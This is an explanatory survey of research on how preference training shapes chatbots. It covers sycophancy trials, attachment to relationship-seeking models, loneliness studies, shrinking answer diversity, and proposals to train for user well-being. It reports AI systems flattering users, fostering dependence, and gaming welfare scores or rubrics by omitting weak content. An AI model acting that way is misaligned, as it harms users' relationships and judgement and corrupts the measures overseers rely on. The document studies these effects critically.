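In real conflicts, sycophantic replies reduced participants' willingness to make amends by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot's competence and integrity 6–9% more. In one experiment, telling some participants that a person had written the reply raised their trust in it but did not detectably change its influence.

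Because participants were randomly assigned, the study shows that agreement and criticism led people to different intentions. It is less clear how much of the difference came from agreement, because the study had no neutral chatbot. The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Criticism may have made some participants more contrite than they would have been without advice. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who became more willing to apologise may not have owed an apology. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, not what later happened to the relationships.

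In a later experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that agreement has a smaller effect when compared with neutrality than with criticism.

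The evidence for a link to preference training is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues argue that training models to satisfy users has probably already made them more sycophantic, but they used instructions to control how sycophantic the models were and didn't test where sycophancy comes from.

### The incentive to flatter

Participants in these experiments preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to repair their relationships. If a developer had used their ratings for training, they would have favoured that behaviour. The other person in the conflict would bear some of the harm but would not rate the chatbot.

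In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then picked one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. If the rest split equally between the other two, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the sycophantic chatbot a lead of 0.88 over each, almost the same as answer B's lead in the café example. As with B, training with a weak penalty would make the sycophantic style almost universal.

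People who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is pleasant, so a hedonist would count it as part of welfare. A vote for the sycophantic chatbot therefore reflects a real benefit, but it does not measure the later harm.

Even companies that never train on ratings have a commercial reason to flatter users, because a company that makes its chatbot more critical risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require companies to audit models for sycophancy before release.

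The incentive has limits, though. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and in Chai's experiments the reward that lengthened conversations most didn't bring the most users back a month later. Participants in the sycophancy studies said which chatbot they would use again when they had only just tried it, and people may feel differently after several weeks.

### Several weeks with a chatbot

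Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants either held 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the person was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical support could be harmful.

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot. The researchers suggest the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points when it was neutral and by 0.13 points when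 it was sycophantic.

The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Three of their four main outcomes showed no significant effect: how understood people felt by others, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves compared with the average person. The sycophantic chatbot also had no detectable effect on the time people spent with others, or on their emotional well-being compared with the other chatbots. The researchers again controlled the behaviour with instructions, so their trial shows the effects of sustained sycophancy, whatever its source.

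*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) bears more closely on what preference data reward. In the study, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. A strongly relationship-seeking version joked, professed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while a version at the other extreme was formal and distant.

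In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful. But those who used them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points higher. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

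These attachments had no discernible effect on mental health or social life. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The estimate for social health was slightly positive (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06). The researchers suggest that the emotional-topics group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

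Developers usually collect preferences after a single exchange. In this trial, the relationship-seeking versions had their largest advantage at that point, nearly three times their advantage at the end. Such ratings would overstate how much people like this behaviour in the long run. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may explain why current models are so sociable. They also found that, across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. That fits their explanation, but models changed in many other ways over those years, so preference training may not be the cause.

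### Loneliness and heavy use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of how chatbot use affects loneliness and dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

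The March 2025 version of the paper reports small differences between these groups. After allowing for time spent, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) later summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The two accounts conflict, but both imply that the conditions made little difference.

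The more widely discussed result is a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers allowed for their starting levels. But the trial couldn't randomise how much people chose to use the chatbot, and a bad month might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to turn to it. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), sets out the preregistered research questions, which concerned voice and type of conversation.

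Participants also used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day. All of them used GPT-4o, and no group went without a chatbot. The trial therefore can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier, and it is even weaker evidence about the effects of preference training.

Other trials compared a chatbot with something else:

- In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group.
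- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of a companion chatbot with three weeks of word games. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, although chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.
- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. It also cites a six-week study of college students in which a chatbot designed for wellness improved well-being compared with not having the app.

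These are effects of chatbots in general, and a chatbot without preference training might have produced the same results if people could have held a conversation with it. The trials also provide little evidence about years of use, or about the small number of people for whom a chatbot becomes a main source of company.

### Essays written with a tuned model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared how a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a tuned model affect the variety of people's writing. The researchers hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced three essays on different topics: one alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 (the base model) and one with suggestions from InstructGPT (the tuned model).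 The researchers then summarised each essay as a list of key points and compared essays on the same topic.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays (0 to 1) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Key points that were distinct | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The figures in the second row depend on how alike two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT's was the lowest at every threshold the researchers tried. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more similar to each other than those in either of the other groups, while essays written with GPT-3 didn't differ significantly in similarity from essays written alone. The two models supplied about the same amount of text, roughly a third of each essay. The text people wrote themselves was no less varied,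 so the loss of variety came mainly from InstructGPT's suggestions.

This is stronger evidence about tuning than any of the relationship trials provide, because the experiment varied the model. It still doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had also been through imitation training, and the two models used, davinci and text-davinci-003, were released separately and may have differed in other ways. The effect was also modest, as similarity was about 5% higher with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. Both models are now several generations old.

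### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different companies' chatbots give similar answers. If so, switching between them won't restore variety. The paper's best-known example used 25 models, each asked 50 times to write a metaphor about time. According to the paper, the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

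Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Other comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. The original researchers had shared answers from 43 models, and in those a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The original description of two clusters was wrong, and the answers were, if anything, more concentrated on a single image than it implied.

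Time was also an unusually favourable example, because answers about it were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, food and the internet. They also question how *Artificial Hivemind* measures similarity. The paper treats two answers as convergent if their similarity score is above 0.8, and compares this with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. But 20–32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The paper's original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt does not explain all of their similarity.

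Neither paper has a matched set of human answers. Many people would probably also compare time to a river, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how much variety the models have lost. We also can't conclude from the similarity between models that preference training caused it, since companies also train on much of the same text.

### A taste for the familiar

Preference collapse can reduce variety, because training can turn a small lead in score into near-certainty. Raters' tastes may also reduce it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the loss of variety after RLHF and DPO to *typicality bias*, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. Raters prefer familiar, typical text to novel alternatives, so the bias is in the data before training starts.

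We can see what this would do by adding it to the formula for the ideal policy. Suppose an answer's reward is its quality, q, plus a bonus for typicality equal to α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The ideal policy is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β) / Z

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each, so only the power matters. In an invented example, the reference model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, to a weaver in 30% and to a thief in 10%.

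| Strength of the bias and penalty | River | Weaver | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.05 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |

The rare answer nearly disappears even though nobody thinks it is worse. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

How much raters favour typical answers probably depends on the kind of novelty. In the French voting data, answers with a more varied vocabulary were more likely to win. But an answer can express a very common idea in unusual words, so this doesn't show whether people prefer familiar ideas.

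Other stages of training may also reduce variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on requests where every option should have been equally likely. The models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. On some requests, the most likely option led by more than 14 in log odds, or more than a million to one. The paper traces this to instruction-following post-training, which includes imitation and isn't the same as preference training.

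Users can recover some of the variety by asking for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a method in which the user requests, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. This suggests that the trained model can still produce the less common ideas. But most people ask for one answer and have no reason to think that millions of others are getting much the same one.

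### Opinions

A narrower range of answers matters more when the question is political or moral. Padmakumar and He cite two 2023 studies, one led by Shibani Santurkar and the other by Esin Durmus, which found that language models don't represent the views of different demographic groups equally. Santurkar's study also confirmed earlier reports that some models tuned on human feedback expressed left-leaning opinions.

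Preference training could shift the opinions a model expresses in several ways. The raters' views may differ from the public's, and their instructions may favour one kind of answer. Even if the raters are representative, preference collapse can turn a modest majority view into almost the only answer. Pretraining text and imitation examples can also favour some groups' opinions, so a finished model's lean doesn't show which stage was responsible. Comparing the model with its base model can isolate the effect of post-training, but can't separate the effect of the raters' comparisons from that of the imitation examples.

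A model's opinions can affect what its users write. Padmakumar and He also cite experiments in which researchers made a writing assistant favour one side of an argument, such as whether social media is good for society, and the opinions people expressed in their writing moved towards that side. Because the researchers chose the slant, these experiments don't show how much influence ordinary preference training has had.

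### Usefulness and access

Despite these harms, preference tuning makes models much more useful. In the original tests of InstructGPT, raters preferred a tuned model to a base model more than 100 times its size. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and people can use a model that follows plain requests without knowing how to prompt a text predictor. This gain is easier to trace to tuning than most of the harms are, because OpenAI compared tuned models directly with untuned ones, although imitation training also contributed. Testing by raters' approval favours a model trained on raters' approval, but InstructGPT also made things up less often.

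How much tuning helps depends on the task. In the essay experiment, writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from InstructGPT and 71% from GPT-3. They wanted continuations of their own text, which a base model already produces, so tuning reduced variety without making the suggestions noticeably more useful. For a question with one right answer, less variety can be an improvement.

Chatbots also reach people who might not otherwise get advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults said they used chatbots for personal support. Many young people said they found it easier to discuss their mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist. For someone with nobody else to ask, the alternative to a sycophantic chatbot may be no advice at all. In the three-week trial, the effects of sycophancy on the main outcomes were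 no stronger among people with weaker social ties.

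## Attempts to train for welfare directly

Hindsight feedback, the agreement penalty and Nash learning each fix a fault in preference training, but all three still optimise for what people prefer. Other proposals make the user's longer-term good part of the target. They change the written standard for a good answer, when someone judges the answer, the tests a model has to pass, or the product built around the model.

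### What the written standards ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave. It lists five things Claude should weigh when helping someone: their immediate desires, their final goals, their unstated standards, their right to make their own decisions, and their well-being, including "the long-term flourishing of the user". For example, if someone says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude should consider whether to address their stress as well as the bug.

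The constitution accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is a test of informed preference. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should help them learn if they have said they want to improve. For welfare more broadly, Askell and colleagues draw instead on views that most people share: flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are corrosive, moralising is disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth show care. These views resemble the platitudes that Hausman uses to decide when choices are evidence of welfare.

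OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

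The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to preference training. OpenAI writes that a model which optimises for immediate approval fails people where they most need it, but that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and raise the point when appropriate. If a user about to send an angry email might regret it later, the model may say so, but it may not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

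The café example is an easy test, because both documents clearly favour answer A, which raises the main risk and leaves the choice to the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A harder hypothetical case is a user who has read the accounts, has decided to invest, and comes back every evening for reassurance. Reassuring them would respect their decision, but concern for their long-term good is a reason to ask why they need reassurance so often.

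### Turning a text into a training signal

A written standard affects a model only if the developer trains on it or includes it in the model's instructions. One way to train on it is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model criticises its own answers against written principles and revises them, producing new training examples. A model also takes over much of the raters' work by judging which of two answers better fits the principles. The developer then trains on these judgements, which are called *AI feedback*.

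The verdicts are comparisons, so the developer can fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to them or use DPO, and the ideal policy has the same formula as before. In an invented example, a judge applying a principle against flattery picks A over B 90% of the time, and the developer adds 50 of its verdicts to the 100 café clicks. A gains 45 wins and B gains 5, which erases B's lead and leaves them tied at 75. With 100 verdicts, A wins 120 of 200 comparisons. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A or B, training on those comparisons at β = 0.1 makes it give A 98% of the time. AI verdicts are cheap, so a developer can produce enough of them to outweigh the raters' choices.

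This changes the standard for judging answers, but the judge is given the same prompt and the same two answers as the raters were. A principle can make it penalise empty praise, but it still has no information about whether the café is losing money or how the user would cope without the savings.

Principles can also conflict. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that the judging model then becomes a "black-box moral arbiter", since it is unclear how it settles disagreements about what the principles mean. In the case of the user who returns every evening, the developer would learn which reply the judging model picked but not whether the choice had a defensible basis.

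A good document also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic believes that explaining the reasons for its principles makes training more likely to produce good values, but accepts that Claude's outputs may not always follow them. For example, Anthropic's reward model in the disempowerment study did little to discourage replies that took over users' decisions. In tests before the October revision, OpenAI found that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Spec. These scores cover the whole document, including whose instructions take priority, so they are weak evidence of how well the models serve users' long-term interests. OpenAI also said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

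### A mode judged on later outcomes

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. People would use this mode for relationships, habits and hard decisions. Immediate preference would remain the objective for coding, summarising and finding information, where users can judge success right away.

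They organise the design around three choices that preference training already makes by default.

| Choice | Preference training | Well-being mode |
|---|---|---|
| When to measure success | At the end of the turn | Later, through regret, clarity or progress towards the user's goals |
| Whose interests count | The current user's | Also other people's, with limits on harm to them and checks on which groups get affirmed or challenged |
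| What role the assistant plays | It complies unless a safety rule applies | The user picks a role, and the assistant may disagree if it gives reasons |

The suggested roles are a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach that challenges them. In the café example, the concierge might draft the offer to the friend, the collaborator might go through the accounts, and the coach might ask what the user would do if the money were gone. The user could overrule the coach or switch to another role at any time.

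In this mode, the assistant would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It could then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Telling them once that the other person is probably just busy does no harm, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, even though comparing single replies would not penalise any of them.

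### Why late outcomes train poorly

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their objective creates a *credit-assignment problem*, the difficulty of working out which of many actions caused a result. Suppose a user has 12 conversations of ten replies each about a career change and answers one follow-up survey two months later. The developer then has only one survey score for all 120 replies. The simplest form of reinforcement learning gives every reply the same credit, so if the move went well, it reinforces flattery in week six as strongly as a useful question in week one.

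With enough users, the developer could tell the useful question from the flattery, because only one of them goes with better results on average. But this may take a very large number of users. About 50 clicks are usually enough to distinguish a 70–30 preference from an even split. If one kind of reply improves the follow-up score by 0.01 standard deviations, however, the developer needs about 157,000 users who received that kind of reply and as many who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a whole new version of the chatbot improves the score by 0.2 standard deviations, about 390 users on each version are enough.

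Judging by these invented numbers, measuring outcomes seems much more practical for choosing between finished models than for training on individual replies. Anderson and colleagues similarly propose using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. They recommend established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and questions about the particular decision.

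Proposed training signals differ in how much effort and time they require. The easiest to collect are features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider another person's perspective, and keeps sympathy separate from agreement. A developer can score these immediately, but first has to check that they predict anything that matters. The most demanding signal comes from comparing whole interaction histories and preferring those that end in less regret. This avoids dividing credit between replies but requires waiting for the outcomes.

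Between these is a model that forecasts the final outcome from an unfinished conversation. The developer can use its forecasts to give each reply some credit immediately, through a technique called potential-based shaping:

extra reward for a reply = forecast after the reply − forecast before it

Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, a flattering reply lowers it to 0.4, and a good question raises it to 0.7. The extra rewards are −0.1 and +0.3. If the real outcome is then 0.6, the developer adds 0.6 and subtracts the last forecast, 0.7. The total is 0.1, the real outcome minus the opening forecast. The chatbot's replies can't change the opening forecast, so the policy with the best real outcomes still has the highest expected total, even if the later forecasts are poor.

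The guarantee holds only while training keeps using real outcomes. If a developer saves time by rewarding the forecasts alone, the forecaster becomes another reward model, which training can overoptimise like any other. Shaping also only helps to pursue an objective that someone has already chosen, as Anderson and colleagues point out. They don't train or test a model in any of these ways.

### Scoring answers for flourishing

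A developer could avoid the wait by scoring answers against a theory of what makes lives go well. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, from research directed by the technology company Gloo. It covers seven dimensions: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith. More than three quarters of its 1,229 questions have a fixed answer, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects such as medicine and philosophy. The rest are requests for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?"

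Language models score the advice, each in the role of an expert on one dimension, using a rubric of 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user can act on the reply. Judges for other dimensions also score the reply if they rate it as relevant to theirs, so a reply about retirement savings that mentions talking to one's family gets a relationships score too. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of its scores for fixed-answer questions, advice on that dimension, and advice on other dimensions that touched on it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average.

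None of the 28 models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72, and the average was 60.

The judges barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Averaged over the seven dimensions, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 68 for advice against 74 for o3. On fixed-answer questions it scored 25 against 79, so most of the difference between the two models comes from those questions. A fluent reply probably satisfies most of the advice rubric, though small models may actually give nearly as good advice. On the four-option fixed-answer questions about character, 11 of the 28 models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because they mishandled the question format.

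Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark measures whether a reply agrees with research on flourishing. They plan to compare the judges with human experts. They also recognise that finding out whether the advice helps anyone flourish would take a study that follows people over time.

Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, propose a broader programme called *positive alignment*. This means developing AI systems that actively support human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users help to define, while staying safe and cooperative. They consider most existing work to be *negative alignment*, which restricts what a model may do but could still leave a chatbot free to flatter people for years.

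They propose changes at every stage, from choosing pretraining text that shows people treating each other well to giving chatbots a memory that ranks a user's long-term projects above passing impulses. For training, they suggest separate rewards for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so that one score doesn't hide a conflict between them. For measurement, they recommend following people over time and looking for short-term signs that predict later welfare. One candidate is whether a user who completes a task with the chatbot's help can later do it alone. This would measure competence, which a comparison alone doesn't measure. They present these proposals as a research agenda and support them partly by analogy with positive psychology, so they offer ideas to try more than evidence that the ideas work.

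### A trial of an app designed for well-being

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how Flourish, an app with a chatbot called Sunnie, affected its users. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges either to use the app or to wait for access. The app asks how the user feels, discusses it briefly, and recommends an activity such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. Students in the app group had to use it at least twice a week for six weeks and used it on 3.5 days a week on average.

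By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those in the waiting group, by 0.33 standard deviations. If we picked one student from each group at random, the one with the app would score higher about 59% of the time. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among app users, who also gained in belonging and resilience. Mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing declined in the waiting group and held steady in the app group. The standardised effects on these trends were small (0.03 to 0.05). The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

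The evidence is weaker than the list of benefits suggests. The significant trends had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and none would pass a strict correction for testing a dozen outcomes, although the gap in positive feelings at week six would. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that students knew whether they had the app, and that those who had it may have felt supported or reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. In the British trial of personal advice, people who discussed their problems with GPT-4o ended up no better off than people who discussed hobbies with it. A comparison of Flourish with another chatbot might also have found no difference.

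Three of the researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and the third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other authors, who ran recruitment and data collection at the colleges, declared no conflicts.

The Flourish trial tests a product built on several language models and doesn't compare ways of training them. If anything, it gives some support to the view that developers should leave training alone and design better products. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against such a design. That is plausible, but the trial can't show whether they are right.

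### Paternalism

A chatbot trained for people's good might overrule them about their own lives. If it is trained on written principles, this can happen without users knowing, because they didn't write the principles and may never read them. It can also happen if the chatbot is trained on a benchmark that rewards one style of advice for everyone. Even harmless advice, such as a suggestion to do gratitude exercises, can become tiresome if an app keeps repeating it.

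Anderson and colleagues mainly reply that users have a choice. Users turn the mode on, see what the developer optimised it for, get a short reason whenever the assistant disagrees, and can override it. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that people consent to from goals that someone else sets for them. They compare consensual guidance to hiring a lawyer, where the client wants better judgement than their own but still makes the decision.

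Letting users choose a mode answers much of the objection, but their wishes can change. Suppose the café user picks the coach on Monday because they know they get carried away, and on Friday asks it to stop raising doubts and just be pleased for them. If the coach agrees, it stops raising doubts just when the user had wanted it to. If it refuses, it puts the user's earlier wish above their present one. Anderson and colleagues would have the coach follow Friday's request, which protects the user's authority but makes the mode somewhat less effective at its purpose. They also concede that defaults, labels and menu wording can steer people, and want providers to audit these.

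Nobody behind these proposals has tested whether people would choose such a mode or stay with it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between unlabelled chatbots, more than half chose the sycophantic one. A label such as "coach" might attract more people, or mainly those who already welcome criticism. An earlier experiment offers a little indirect evidence on stated reasons, since people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system justified badly. But it tested whether advice persuades people, not whether they feel respected when a chatbot disagrees with them.

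### Disagreement about the good life

Any measure of welfare also depends on a view of what welfare is, and the Flourishing AI Benchmark shows how much that choice can affect scores. Its framework comes mainly from a Harvard programme whose director regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a separate dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Every model scored lowest on faith, and without it o3's overall score would be 78 instead of 72. A secular reader may object to including faith, which a religious reader may consider the most important part of welfare.

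The constitution avoids some of this by relying on views that nearly everyone shares, and Anderson and colleagues say their proposal doesn't depend on any one philosophical doctrine. This works for flattery and isolation, but less well when shared values conflict, as savings and loyalty to a friend may in the café example. A similar difficulty arises even with uncontroversial measures. The Flourish app increased positive feelings but had no detectable effect on stress, so whether it improved students' lives overall depends on how much weight each deserves.

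The usual replies are to let more people write the standard or to have several standards. In *collective constitutional AI*, a developer takes the principles from public deliberation. Laukkonen and colleagues go further by proposing that communities adapt models to their own values, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. Both approaches widen the group that decides, but a public can also be wrong about what is good for a particular user. The developer also still has to choose a default for people who never pick a standard. The Flourish trial did not test either approach, because everyone in the app group received the same app.

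### Gaming a welfare score

The formula for the ideal policy doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. If the developer replaces raters' approval with a welfare score, training makes answers more common in proportion to exp(score/β), including answers that score well because of a flaw in the measure.

The benchmark has such a flaw because a judge for another dimension scores a reply only if the reply touches on that dimension. Advice about investing in the café can lose points for relationships by mentioning the friendship clumsily, but not by leaving it out. Hilliard and colleagues admit that their method can't distinguish a complete answer from an incomplete one in such cases. This matters little when testing finished models, but a model trained on the score could learn to leave out whatever it handles badly.

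Later outcomes are harder to game than a judge's verdict, but most of the proposed measures rely on what people report. A chatbot can reduce reported regret by improving decisions or by persuading people that their decisions were good. As in the shopping tests, regret also depends on what people find out. A user who invests in a café and loses the money knows it, while one who decides against investing may never learn that the café would have done well. Training to minimise regret could therefore favour caution even when a risk is worth taking.

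The most common reply is to use several measures. Anderson and colleagues propose training on helpfulness, truthfulness and support for the user's agency as separate targets, with explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement. The geometric mean has a similar purpose, because a model can't make up for a low score on one dimension with a high score on another. But it also gives the most reward for improving the lowest score, which for o3 is faith, the dimension people disagree about most. Raising o3's faith score by 12 points, from 43 to 55, would add about 2.6 points to its total, while raising its finance score by 12 points, from 88 to 100, would add 1.3.

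Training on several measures has been partially tested once, in the runs that used rubrics. Those rubrics contained many separate criteria, but training still raised the rubric score while an outside score fell. Because the outside score revealed the problem, a developer who trains on some measures of welfare has good reason to reserve others for checking. At least one of these should be a measure that doesn't depend on the user's own account, such as whether the user's savings are still there a year later.
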